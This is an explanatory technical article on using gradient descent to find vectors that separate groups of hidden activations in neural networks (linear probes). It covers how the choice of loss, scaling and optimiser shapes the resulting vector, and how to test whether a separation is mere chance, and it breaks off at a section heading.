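# Finding vectors that separate groups of hidden activations by gradient descent, and checking what they mean

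## What a separating vector is and the three questions asked of it

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, mostly by taking weighted sums and applying a simple function to each, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The list of d numbers that a hidden layer produces for one input is called the activation, written h = (h1, ..., hd), and each position in the list is called a unit. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody decides what a given unit should stand for, and the raw numbers mean little to a person.

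A list of d numbers is also a point in a space of d dimensions, so a thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020), an interactive article, projects such clouds from small image classifiers onto a screen. In the final layer, all the points start near the centre and move during training towards separate corners, one for each class of image.

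A separating vector does this with a single dimension. Multiplying an activation h entry by entry with a vector w, which is also a list of d numbers, and adding the products gives one number, the projection w·h = w1h1 + ... + wdhd. For two groups of inputs, such as pictures of cats and pictures of dogs, w is a separating vector if most of the cats' projections are above some threshold and most of the dogs' are below it. The separation is perfect if one threshold puts every input on the correct side.

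### Where the method comes from

Statisticians were finding separating vectors long before anyone studied hidden activations. *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (Fisher, 1936) used four measurements of three species of iris and looked for the weighted sum of the four that made the gap between the species' averages largest relative to the spread within a species. *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements* (Fisher, 1938) described the result as the linear function that discriminates between chosen classes better than any other. *A Projection Pursuit Algorithm for Exploratory Data Analysis* (Friedman and Tukey, 1974) developed a procedure that needs no labels. It scores each projection of the data by how interesting it looks, then optimises that score over directions. Gradient search for a separating vector combines Fisher's labelled groups with this kind of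 numerical search.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea systematically to the layers of deep image classifiers and called the tool a probe. At each layer they fitted a linear classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries for each class and converts the sums into probabilities. They trained its weights to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the correct class receives more probability. No gradient passed from the probe back into the network. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points. With two classes, the probabilities for a given activation depend only on a threshold and the difference between the two lists of weights, and that difference is a separating vector.

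Alain and Bengio found that classes become easier to separate with depth. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the probe's error on held-out images was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first residual block (a group of layers whose output the network adds to their input), and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. The error rose only once between blocks, from 0.76 to 0.77. These errors are not fully comparable, because Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image before probing, so the probe received three numbers at the input and 2,048 at the end. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so the number of channels can't be the whole explanation. Inception v3, another large image classifier, and a small network for handwritten digits showed a similar trend.

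A layer computes its activation from the layer before it, so it can lose information about the class but cannot add any. The class can still become easier to extract with a weighted sum as depth increases, even in an untrained network. Alain and Bengio also probed the digit network before training, and its random layers already reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Studies of language models often report the clearest separation in the middle layers, so the rise with depth doesn't always hold for these models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern and lists the reason for it as an open problem.

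### Three questions

Someone who has found a separating vector may want to learn any of three things from it, and the three are easy to confuse.

**Can the label be decoded?** It can if projections onto some vector predict the label on new data. More precisely, Lee and colleagues say that a layer linearly represents a label if some linear function of the activation predicts the label with an average loss below a stated tolerance. This definition applies to a fixed network, layer, label and distribution of inputs, and changing any of them may change the answer. The evidence is a score, such as accuracy on held-out inputs, and it hardly matters which vector produced it.

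**Along which direction do the groups differ?** The answer to this question is the vector itself. The simplest candidate is the difference of means, which is the average activation of one group minus that of the other. A probe's weights are also a list of d numbers, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that they behave differently from a difference of means when the activations change scale. Suppose someone doubles every value of one unit and halves the weights that later layers apply to it, so that the network computes exactly what it did before. The difference of means doubles at that unit, but a probe's weight there must halve to keep the projections the same. This is because the difference of means describes how activations change from one group to the other, while the probe's weights are used to measure activations. Converting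 one into the other requires an extra assumption about how to measure lengths and angles in the space.

**Does the output depend on that direction?** The network uses a component of its activations if changing that component alters the output. Labelled activations alone cannot show this, because they do not include the later layers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, attributes the problem to training the probe after the network, when the network's own task is no longer involved. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language networks on data in which a grammatical property such as tense had the same value in every example, so the property could not help with the task. Probes for the property did about as well on these networks as on networks whose task required it.

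Lee and colleagues call the decoding claim "representation formation" and the claim about the output "representation use", and they criticize the literature for often conflating the two. They also describe how Park and colleagues earlier tried to unify three versions of the claim that networks represent concepts as directions: that the differences between matched examples share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. These are close to the three questions above. Park and colleagues show that the versions coincide under a suitable choice of inner product (a rule for lengths and angles), but their proof covers only the last layer, just before the network converts its activation into a prediction, and not the middle layers, where much of the probing happens.

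### Where the labels come from

The groups need labels, which can come from three places. In Belinkov's notation, y is the true answer to the network's task, ŷ is the answer the network gives, and z is some other property of the input. For example, z is part of speech when a researcher probes for it in a network that rates the sentiment of a text.

Alain and Bengio used the true class as the label. A good score means that the layer holds the information the task requires, but the probe may be right on inputs that the network gets wrong, so it does not necessarily describe the network's decision. Some other property may not even be connected to the task, and the result depends heavily on how the researcher defines it. The standard example is OthelloGPT, a network trained on records of the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when they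 classified pieces as black or white, but 99% at the fourth layer when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. The first result alone could be mistaken for evidence that the network has no linear representation of the board.

Labels taken from the network's own answers are the most closely tied to its behaviour. A variant groups inputs by whether the network answers correctly. *Probing Network Decisions* (2025) describes a small auxiliary network that uses a classifier's hidden layer to predict whether the classifier's answer is correct. When the auxiliary network predicted a correct answer, the classifier gave its top answer a higher probability and spread less over the alternatives, which suggests that the auxiliary network detected the classifier's uncertainty. If a network's final step is linear, its own answers are bound to be separable in the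 layer just before that step, so finding a vector that separates them there shows nothing new.

### A layer with many perfect answers

A layer small enough to work out by hand shows how far the three questions can come apart. Let each input carry a group signal s, which is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and some noise n, which averages zero and is independent of s. The hidden layer has three units:

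h1 = s + n, h2 = n, h3 = s.

The output equals h1, and the network predicts "group +1" when the output is positive. The readout vector, which is the direction in activation space along which the output varies, is therefore u = (1, 0, 0).

Which vectors separate the groups? For any vector (a, c, b) the projection is

a(s + n) + cn + bs = (a + b)s + (a + c)n.

The noise cancels exactly when c = −a, so every vector of the form (a, −a, b) has the projection (a + b)s. If a + b > 0, every activation in one group projects to a + b and every activation in the other projects to −(a + b). Infinitely many vectors therefore separate the groups perfectly, with no spread within either group. The table shows three of them on four inputs, along with the output.

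| s | n | activation h | (0, 0, 1)·h | (1, −1, 0)·h | (3, −3, −2)·h | output h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| +1 | −2 | (−1, −2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 2 | (1, 2, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The vector (0, 0, 1) has only an h3 component. It separates the groups perfectly, but setting h3 to any value leaves the output unchanged. The readout vector (1, 0, 0) alone determines the output, but it separates the groups less well than any of the three because the noise moves the second and fourth inputs to the wrong side. A search that rewards clean separation will therefore not select the readout vector.

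The group averages are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1), so the difference of means is (2, 0, 2), which isn't in the family (a, −a, b). In this layer, the label is perfectly decodable, the groups differ along (2, 0, 2), and the output depends on (1, 0, 0).

Changing the labels doesn't fix the method. If the groups are the network's own answers, so that the label is the sign of s + n, the readout vector now separates them perfectly. But so does (0, 1, 1), whose projection is h2 + h3 = n + s, even though the output isn't computed from h2 or h3.

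A better score could not pick out the right vector. In this layer h1 = h2 + h3 for every input, so the vector (1, −1, −1) always has projection zero, and adding any multiple of it to w leaves all the projections unchanged. Starting from (0, 0, 1), adding it once gives (1, −1, 0) and adding it three times gives (3, −3, −2), which is why those columns of the table are identical. Accuracy, the overlap between the groups and the distance between their averages depend only on the projections and the labels, so they are identical too. (A score might favour vectors with a larger a + b, because they stretch the projections by a constant factor, but it still couldn't choose among vectors with the same a + b.) New data won't help either, because h1 = h2 + h3 holds for new inputs too. A held-out test can establish that s is present in the layer, but not which of these vectors, if any, has to do with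 the output.

Only something outside the projections can break the tie. It may be a fact about the search, such as where gradient descent starts, or evidence about the later layers, such as how the output changes when someone edits the activation.

The example is artificial, but other networks share its main feature. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe a network that adds three integers i, j and k, with hidden units holding i + j, i + j + k and k. The output uses only the i + j + k unit, yet a probe recovers i + j and k perfectly from the other two. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance* (2022) considers a language model that holds two identical copies of a signal about sentence structure, and reports similar redundancy in trained models.

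In a trained network the copies will rarely match exactly, so different vectors will get slightly different scores. These differences show little beyond which copy of the label is least noisy. In the three-unit layer, that copy is h3.

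## How the gradient search is run and what it returns

Infinitely many vectors separate the groups equally well in the three-unit layer, but a gradient search returns only one. Which one depends on the loss, the scale of the units, the starting vector, the optimiser and when the search stops. The researcher makes most of these choices, often by accepting a software default, and different choices can produce a very different vector.

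### Preparing the activations

The researcher runs N labelled inputs through the trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and stores an activation h_i and a label y_i (+1 or −1) for each input. The researcher should set aside some inputs at this point for testing.

A language model produces an activation at every layer for every token, which is a word or part of a word, so the researcher has to choose both a layer and a position. The last token is a common choice because the model predicts the next token from there. An activation at an earlier position can affect that prediction only if a later layer moves its content to the last position. Position also affects how well the label fits, because a probe for "plural" at the noun itself may do little more than recognise the word.

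The next step is usually to centre the activations by subtracting each unit's average, and to scale them by dividing by each unit's standard deviation. Scaling keeps units with large values from dominating the search. The averages and standard deviations should come from the training inputs only.

### Three losses, and a vector that needs no search

The signed projection of input i is u_i = y_i(w·h_i + b), where b sets the threshold. This projection is positive if the input is on the correct side. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces w with w − η∇L, where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size.

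**Logistic loss** is the two-class form of cross-entropy:

L = (1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−u_i))

∇L = −(1/N) Σ p_i y_i h_i, with p_i = 1/(1 + exp(u_i)).

Here p_i is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong group. Each step therefore adds to w a weighted sum of the activations, with a minus sign for the second group. The inputs that the classifier gets most wrong have the largest weights.

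**Hinge loss** is the average of max(0, 1 − u_i). Its gradient is −(1/N) Σ y_i h_i, summed only over inputs with u_i < 1. Once every signed projection reaches 1, the gradient is zero and the search stops. In the three-unit layer, a hinge search that starts at (6, −6, −4) never moves, because every signed projection is already 2.

**The Fisher ratio** is a score to maximise, the squared gap between the group averages divided by the spread within the groups:

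J(w) = (w·δ)² / (wᵀSw)

∇J = 2(w·δ)/(wᵀSw) × [δ − (w·δ)/(wᵀSw) × Sw].

Here δ is the difference of means and S is the covariance matrix within the groups. The bracket is zero when Sw is proportional to δ, so if S has an inverse, the best vector is S⁻¹δ, which can be computed directly without gradient descent. In the three-unit layer, S has no inverse because only the noise varies within a group, and the ratio is infinite for every vector (a, −a, b) with a + b ≠ 0. The usual fix is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to S. As that multiple shrinks to zero, the answer approaches the direction (1, −1, 2).

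The difference of means δ can be computed without a search. If a logistic search starts at w = 0 and b = 0, every p_i is initially ½, so with groups of equal size its first step is exactly (η/4)δ.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how well groups separate along the difference of means, a logistic regression direction and the direction from linear discriminant analysis, which maximises Fisher's ratio. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Across 36 datasets, behaviours whose groups separated better along the difference of means were also easier to steer reliably. That correlation compares different behaviours under one fixed method, so it doesn't show that, for a single behaviour, the vector with the cleanest separation would steer best.

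### Where the logistic search ends up

If the groups overlap along every direction, the logistic loss has a finite minimum, and a long enough search finds it. If some vector separates them perfectly, the loss has no minimum. Doubling a separating vector doubles every signed projection and lowers the loss, so w keeps growing as the search continues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, contrasts this with linear regression, which has finite solutions. When the groups are separable, only the direction w approaches is meaningful.

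Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out that direction. They proved that for any starting vector and any small enough step size,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t counts steps, ŵ is the shortest vector whose signed projections are all at least 1, and ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin direction: among vectors of length one, it makes the smallest signed projection as large as possible.

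This happens because the weights p_i are close to exp(−u_i) late in the search, so the inputs with the smallest signed projections supply nearly the whole gradient. Each step then adds the activations of those inputs, called support vectors, to w, and eventually w consists almost entirely of them.

The argument needs a loss that falls off exponentially. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that losses with heavier tails need not lead to the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues' theorem also has no threshold b. A researcher who adds one by appending a 1 to every activation gets the vector that minimises ‖w‖² + b², which is not the usual maximum-margin solution. Centring the activations can then change the direction of w as well as the threshold.

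The limit can be found by hand in the three-unit layer. Vectors that cancel the noise and give the projection s have the form (a, −a, 1 − a), with squared length 2a² + (1 − a)². This is smallest at a = 1/3, which gives (1/3, −1/3, 2/3), or (1, −1, 2) after rescaling. A vector that lets some noise through can be slightly shorter, but the noise reduces the smallest signed projection. If the noise reaches at least 0.5 in both directions in both groups, this reduction outweighs the benefit of the shorter length, and the limit is (1, −1, 2). If the noise only reaches 0.25, the limit is (3, −1, 4), and with no noise it is (1, 0, 1), the difference of means. The network reads only h1 in all three cases.

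The vector's direction approaches its limit very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls like 1/t, while the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t for almost every dataset. Suppose the noise in the three-unit layer is always +1 or −1, each equally often in both groups, and the search starts at zero with a step size of 0.1. The table rescales each vector so that its first entry is 1.

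| Steps | Loss | Direction of w | Angle from (1, −1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | (1, 0, 1) | 30° |
| 100 | 0.07 | (1, −0.48, 1.48) | 11° |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | (1, −0.79, 1.79) | 3.8° |
| 10 million | 0.0000007 | (1, −0.89, 1.89) | 1.9° |

The first step puts every training input on the correct side. Later steps change the vector but not the accuracy, and going from ten thousand steps to ten million only halves the remaining angle.

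The vector that the search returns therefore depends on when it stops. Early in the search, w is near the difference of means, and it later turns until it is near the maximum-margin vector. Neither the accuracy nor the training loss indicates how far w still has to turn. An easy check is to save w after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps and measure the angles between the saved vectors.

A rise in the loss on held-out inputs, which many researchers treat as the signal to stop, can also be misleading. As w grows, the classifier's predictions become more confident, and any held-out input on the wrong side adds more to the loss. Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the validation error instead. They trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data, and between pass 50 and pass 4,000 its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

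Nacson and colleagues speed up convergence to the maximum-margin vector by taking larger steps as the gradient shrinks, which improves the rate to log(t)/√t for the exponential loss. A support vector machine solver can also compute this vector directly.

### What scaling does

If the researcher divides each unit j's activation by its standard deviation σ_j before the search, setting w_j = v_j/σ_j converts the resulting vector v back to the original units exactly. However, w may differ from the vector the search would have returned without scaling.

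A gradient step in the scaled units changes w_j by −η/σ_j² times the gradient with respect to w_j, so scaling gives each unit its own step size. On separable data, scaling also changes which separating vector the search approaches, from the one that minimises Σw_j² to the one that minimises Σσ_j²w_j².

With noise of ±1, the standard deviations in the three-unit layer are √2, 1 and 1. Standardising changes the limit from (1, −1, 2) to (1, −1, 3), converted back to the original scale. Larger rescalings change it much more. Multiplying h3 by 10 before the search gives a converted vector of (1, −1, 200), and dividing it by 10 gives (50, −50, 1). A reader would conclude from the first vector that the label is in h3, and from the second that it is in the difference between h1 and h2. All of these vectors separate the groups perfectly, and they all come from the same network.

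The dependence on scale disappears if the problem has a unique finite solution. The best vector for the Fisher ratio converts back to the same direction at any scale if S is invertible and nothing has been added to it. The same holds for the logistic loss without a penalty if the groups overlap along every direction and the activations vary along every dimension. Neither set of conditions is likely to hold in a wide layer with few inputs.

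### The starting vector, weight decay and Adam

The gradient of the logistic or hinge loss with respect to w is always a weighted sum of the training activations, so plain gradient descent never changes the part of the starting vector that is orthogonal to all of them.

In the three-unit layer, h1 = h2 + h3, so the activations never vary along (1, −1, −1). A search that starts from zero gives w no component along that direction, but a random start can leave one of any size. If the start has length one and points along that direction, then with the noise and step size from the table above, w points 26° out of the activations' plane after 100 steps and still 5° out after ten million. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues holds for every start because w eventually grows long enough that the leftover component hardly affects its direction, but the length of w grows only as log t.

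The leftover can be much larger in a real network. If a layer has 4,096 units and the researcher uses 1,000 inputs, at least 3,096 dimensions receive no gradient. On average, about three quarters of the squared length of a random start lies in those dimensions. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that separable data with more dimensions than examples has infinitely many separating directions, and only some of them generalise well. Starting at zero takes no extra work and removes this source of arbitrariness.

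Weight decay also removes the orthogonal part. It adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, so each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ before adding the gradient term. The gradient term adds nothing to the orthogonal part, so that part shrinks towards zero. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, 37% of it remains after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

The penalty also gives the loss a finite minimum, whose location depends on λ. In the three-unit layer with noise of ±1, the minimum lies along (1, −0.69, 1.69) for λ = 0.01 and along (1, −0.18, 1.18) for λ = 1. With a strong penalty, the search returns nearly the difference of means. Soudry and colleagues cite a proof by Rosset and others that the minimum's direction approaches the maximum-margin direction as λ goes to zero, and note that a fixed positive λ generally gives a different vector.

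Adam, which many people use by default, can take steps outside the space that the activations span. It keeps running averages of each entry's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by ε plus the square root of the second, where ε is a small constant. If ε is negligible and the gradient changes slowly, every entry moves by roughly the same amount per step, whatever the size of its gradient. The step is then roughly proportional to the vector of the gradient's signs, which need not lie in that space.

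This happens by the second step in the running example. Starting from zero, Adam's first step is along (1, 0, 1). From the second step on, the first and third entries of w increase and the second decreases, so w moves roughly along (1, −1, 1). This movement has a component along (1, −1, −1), a direction in which no activation varies. Adam therefore gives w a component in that direction, although w started with none.

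*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam, run on the full dataset, approaches a different maximum-margin vector, defined by fixing the largest entry of w instead of its length. In the three-unit layer, this vector is exactly (1, −1, 1). Its projection is 2s, so it separates the groups perfectly, as (1, −1, 2) does.

The proof ignores ε, which PyTorch sets to 10⁻⁸ by default. With any positive ε, the gradients eventually shrink until ε dominates the denominator, and Adam turns into ordinary gradient descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) calculates how long this takes when the step size decreases over time. If the step size falls like 1/√t, Adam's steps come to resemble gradient steps after a number of iterations proportional to (log 1/ε)². By then w is long, and turning it towards the ordinary maximum-margin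 direction takes a number of iterations that grows like a power of 1/ε. If the step size falls like 1/t, that number is exponential in a power of 1/ε. Training a probe with Adam on the full dataset will therefore probably end long before the probe reaches the vector that gradient descent approaches. The theorem does not cover constant step sizes.

Soudry and colleagues compared gradient descent with Adam after multiplying one of two input coordinates by 20. Over two million passes, gradient descent approached the maximum-margin line and Adam didn't. Batch size can also affect which vector Adam finds. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step provably converges to the ordinary maximum-margin vector. "Trained with Adam" is therefore an incomplete description of a vector that someone means to interpret.

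### Searching for several vectors

One vector may not capture everything in a layer that differs between the groups, and running the same search again from zero returns the same vector. The researcher can instead search for k vectors at once and require them to be orthogonal, either by penalising their overlaps or by re-orthogonalising them after every step. Orthogonality also depends on the scale, because vectors that are orthogonal in standardised units are generally not orthogonal when converted back to the original units.

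Iterative nullspace projection finds the vectors one at a time:

1. Train a linear probe and take its vector w.
2. Remove that component from every activation, replacing h with h − (w·h / w·w)w.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than guessing.

The number of rounds is not a reliable count of the places where the network stores the label, because it can change with the first vector found, even for the same layer and signal s. In the three-unit layer, if the first vector is (1, −1, 2), removing it turns (s + n, n, s) into (n + s/2, n + s/2, 0). The label is still partly decodable, with 75% accuracy when the noise is ±1. The second vector is (1, 1, 0), and removing it leaves only zeros, so the procedure ends with two vectors. If the first vector is instead (0, 0, 1), removing it leaves (s + n, n, 0), which (1, −1, 0) separates perfectly. Removing (1,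 −1, 0) and then (1, 1, 0) leaves only zeros, so the procedure ends with three vectors.

With more than two classes, a researcher may want one vector per class. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021) considers three ways to define that vector, none of which needs gradient descent. All three start by centring the activations of all classes together. The first then uses the class's mean. The second uses the direction along which the class's activations have the largest average squared projection. The third uses the class's first principal component, which is the direction along which its activations vary most around their own mean. Hoyt and Owen use the third and note that it describes the shape of a class's cloud of points, not the differences between class means.

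In the three-unit layer with noise of ±1, the three definitions give (1, 0, 1), (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) for the group with s = +1. The third vector is the direction of the noise alone, and the two groups' projections onto it, s + 2n, overlap. The third definition worked better in Hoyt and Owen's image classifiers, probably because the clouds of activations stretched outwards from a common centre, so the direction of greatest variation was close to that of the class mean. In one network, the car and truck vectors started out roughly parallel and were nearly perpendicular by layer 18, although the two clouds still overlapped a good deal there.

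These projections also showed structure that the labels left out. In a network that sorted pictures of clothing, the projections of bags formed two separate humps in the middle layers, and these nearly merged by the last layer. The bags at the two extremes were of quite different kinds. Training a vector to separate bags from everything else would not have pushed it to distinguish these kinds.

### Losses that need restarts

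The logistic and hinge losses are convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Other natural scores, such as a smoothed count of errors, the average of 1/(1 + exp(u_i)), lack this guarantee. An input far on the wrong side contributes almost nothing to the gradient of this score, so the search may leave it there, whereas it would still contribute substantially to the gradient of the logistic loss. Scores that measure the overlap of two histograms can have the same problem.

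The usual remedy is to run the search from many random starts and keep the best result. Keeping the best of fifty results makes a clean separation more likely to occur by chance, so any control has to include the restarts.

The researcher can also use the restarts to check whether different runs found the same way of separating the groups, by comparing the projections as well as the vectors. In the three-unit layer, one run might end at (0, 0, 1) and another at (3, −3, −2). These vectors give the same projections, but the cosine of the angle between them is −0.43, so the findings would look unrelated or even opposed if the researcher compared only the vectors. If the projections differ too, the runs have found different ways of separating the groups.

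### What people report from toy networks

First-hand accounts of work on small networks rarely describe such a search in full. The 2023 posts by the LessWrong user RGRGRG come close to one without running it. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* analyzes a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that Stephen Casper had trained as a puzzle. The transformer received two numbers, X and Y, between 0 and 112 and gave each pair one of two labels, shown in the post as red and blue.

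RGRGRG fitted logistic regressions to the activations after the attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. The regressions grouped activations by the value of X or Y, not by the network's two answers, and recovered X with 100% accuracy and Y with 78%. RGRGRG called the accuracy for X "higher than expected" but found no error in the code, and concluded that attention passes on X completely and Y only in part. A linear probe like these regressions can't by itself show that Y is only partly passed on, because the activations could contain information about Y that a weighted sum doesn't recover.

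The post gives other evidence that the network processes the two numbers differently. Replacing the output of all eight attention heads (the parallel parts of the attention layer) with its average left 92.9% of the network's answers unchanged. Keeping the original output of two of the heads, which RGRGRG believed carried a noisy version of Y, raised this to 98.9%.

RGRGRG took the difference between the two output weight vectors to find out which label each later unit favoured. This direction comes straight from the network's weights, so finding it requires no labelled groups. RGRGRG deliberately chose four of the 1,024 units, and these were enough to reproduce 98.7% of the answers. RGRGRG argues from these units' patterns that the network follows rules for colouring each row of the grid.

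*Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, an earlier post on the same network, argues instead that the network had not learned the original labelling function. Casper summarised this account as interpolation between nearby points. The probe results don't show which explanation is right, because a network that interpolates would also need information about X and Y. RGRGRG acknowledged that there was no clear way to check either explanation.

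RGRGRG also built a transformer by hand, setting its weights to carry out the proposed rules, and it matched the original labelling function perfectly. This shows that the rules can work, but not that the trained network follows them, as RGRGRG acknowledges in the post. In *Seeking feedback on my mechanistic interpretability research*, a post from September 2023, RGRGRG reported that setting weights by hand had revealed a part of the network's mechanism that the earlier analysis had missed.

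## Checking that the separation is not chance

A gradient search returns a vector even when the labels are meaningless. If a layer has many units and the researcher has few inputs, the search can perfectly separate two randomly chosen groups. To judge a clean separation, the researcher therefore has to know how often the same search would do as well on random labels.

### How cheap perfect separation is

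Take N activations in d dimensions and give each one a label, +1 or −1, by coin toss. There are 2^N possible labellings. Cover and Efron give the exact number of them, C(N, d), for which some vector w puts every activation on the correct side of zero. Written out with binomial coefficients, the number is

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + ... + (N−1 choose d−1)].

The result is usually named after Thomas Cover, who applied it to pattern recognition in 1965, but Steiner had proved the underlying geometric theorem for two and three dimensions in 1826.

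The formula comes from adding one activation at a time. If a vector separates the first N activations, it still separates them all after one more is added, for at least one label of the new activation. Both labels work exactly when some separating vector has projection zero on the new activation, because tilting that vector slightly can put the activation on either side. The vectors with projection zero on the new activation form a space of d − 1 dimensions, so both labels work for C(N, d−1) of the labellings. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), the rule behind Pascal's triangle, and applying it repeatedly gives the sum above.

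Dividing by 2^N gives the chance that some vector separates random labels. It equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For a layer with 64 units:

| Inputs | Chance of perfect separation |
|---|---|
| 64 or fewer | 1 |
| 100 | 0.998 |
| 128 | 0.5 |
| 150 | 0.04 |
| 200 | less than 0.000001 |

The chance is exactly one half at N = 2d, and it falls more steeply around that point as d grows. The notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give a Gaussian approximation for large N. For 4,096 units, the approximation gives a chance above 99.9% at 7,900 inputs and below 0.1% at 8,500. A researcher who probes such a layer with 1,000 inputs, far fewer than 2d, can reach 100% training accuracy with any labels.

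The formula assumes that the activations are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. If the activations span fewer dimensions than the layer has units, d is the number of dimensions they span. A threshold b adds one dimension. In the three-unit layer, h1 = h2 + h3, so the activations lie in a plane and d is 2. Even then, the four inputs in the first table of the running example are too few to rule out chance, because some vector separates the groups perfectly for four of the six ways to put two inputs in each group.

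Training accuracy can't be trusted even with more than 2d inputs, where d is the number of units. If the labels are random and the activations are Gaussian, an ordinary least-squares fit to N inputs classifies a fraction of about Φ(√(d/(N−d))) of them correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 64 units, this is 75% for 200 inputs, even though perfect separation is practically impossible with that many inputs, and 60% for 1,000 inputs.

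### Data piling

Chance separation can look even cleaner than the counting formula suggests. w and b send every input in one group to exactly +1 and every input in the other to exactly −1 if they satisfy w·h_i + b = y_i for each input. This gives n equations in d + 1 unknowns, so a solution generally exists once d ≥ n − 1. A histogram of the projections then shows only two spikes, whatever the labels are. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) calls this complete data piling and credits the result to Ahn and Marron.

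*Distance Weighted Discrimination* (Marron and Todd, 2002; later version with Ahn, 2007) described a partial form of piling in support vector machines, in which many examples pile up at the margin when dimensions outnumber examples. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, run for long enough, approaches the same maximum-margin vector, so it will tend to produce the same piling.

Projecting onto any piling vector leaves zero spread within each group, so the Fisher ratio can't be used to choose among these vectors. The maximal data piling direction is the piling vector that puts the two groups' projections farthest apart. According to *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, the formula for this direction agrees with Fisher's discriminant when d < n − 1, where complete piling no longer occurs.

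Projecting new inputs onto the vector shows whether the piling is an accident of the sample. Suppose 50 activations are pure Gaussian noise in 1,000 dimensions, with variance 1 in each, and w is the shortest vector for which their projections exactly equal their random labels, +1 and −1. The length of w is about √(50/949), or 0.23, so new inputs from either "group" project to values around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.23, and the two spikes disappear. In the three-unit layer, (1, −1, 0) also piles each group on a single value, but it does so for every new input too, because the noise cancels in the layer itself.

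### Structure in pure noise

The same problem arises without labels. Someone might search for any projection with two humps and then ask what distinguishes the inputs in each hump. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, worked out what such a search can find in Gaussian data with no structure, as the number of dimensions p and the number of examples n both grow. The answer depends on the ratio p/n:

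- If p/n goes to infinity, some projection of the noise approximates any distribution one cares to name, including two tight clusters.
- If p/n settles at a positive constant, some non-Gaussian shapes remain possible and others don't.
- If p/n goes to zero, every projection looks Gaussian.

The first result holds for any score the search uses, so a better measure of "interestingness" does not protect against chance separation. Allowing w to use only a few of the p variables does protect against it, because all such projections of the noise then look Gaussian in the limit. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) studies a different restriction, removing directions already known to contain only Gaussian noise.

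A search may not find every projection that exists. Zhou and Montanari (2022), in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*, studied which distributions projections of Gaussian noise can have when n/d stays constant. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, ask which of these an efficient algorithm can find. They answer this exactly for algorithms whose output changes only moderately when the data change a little, including many gradient-based methods. They propose that a projection suggests real structure if its distribution is outside the set these algorithms can find. This standard is attractive, but it assumes that the alternative is independent Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, and hidden activations are rarely like that. For a trained network, running the search on a suitable control is easier than looking up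 a theoretical limit.

Eppert, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar, in *Recovering Imbalanced Clusters via Gradient-Based Projection Pursuit*, study the opposite case, where one direction contains two clusters and all others contain noise. Their method uses a fresh batch of examples at every gradient step, which keeps the search from fitting chance patterns in one batch. They also note that the number of examples needed to confirm structure along a given direction is usually roughly proportional to d, but finding the direction in reasonable time can take far more, on the order of d² for two clusters of equal size. So a held-out set much too small for finding a direction may still be large enough to check it.

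### Why a random direction is the wrong comparison

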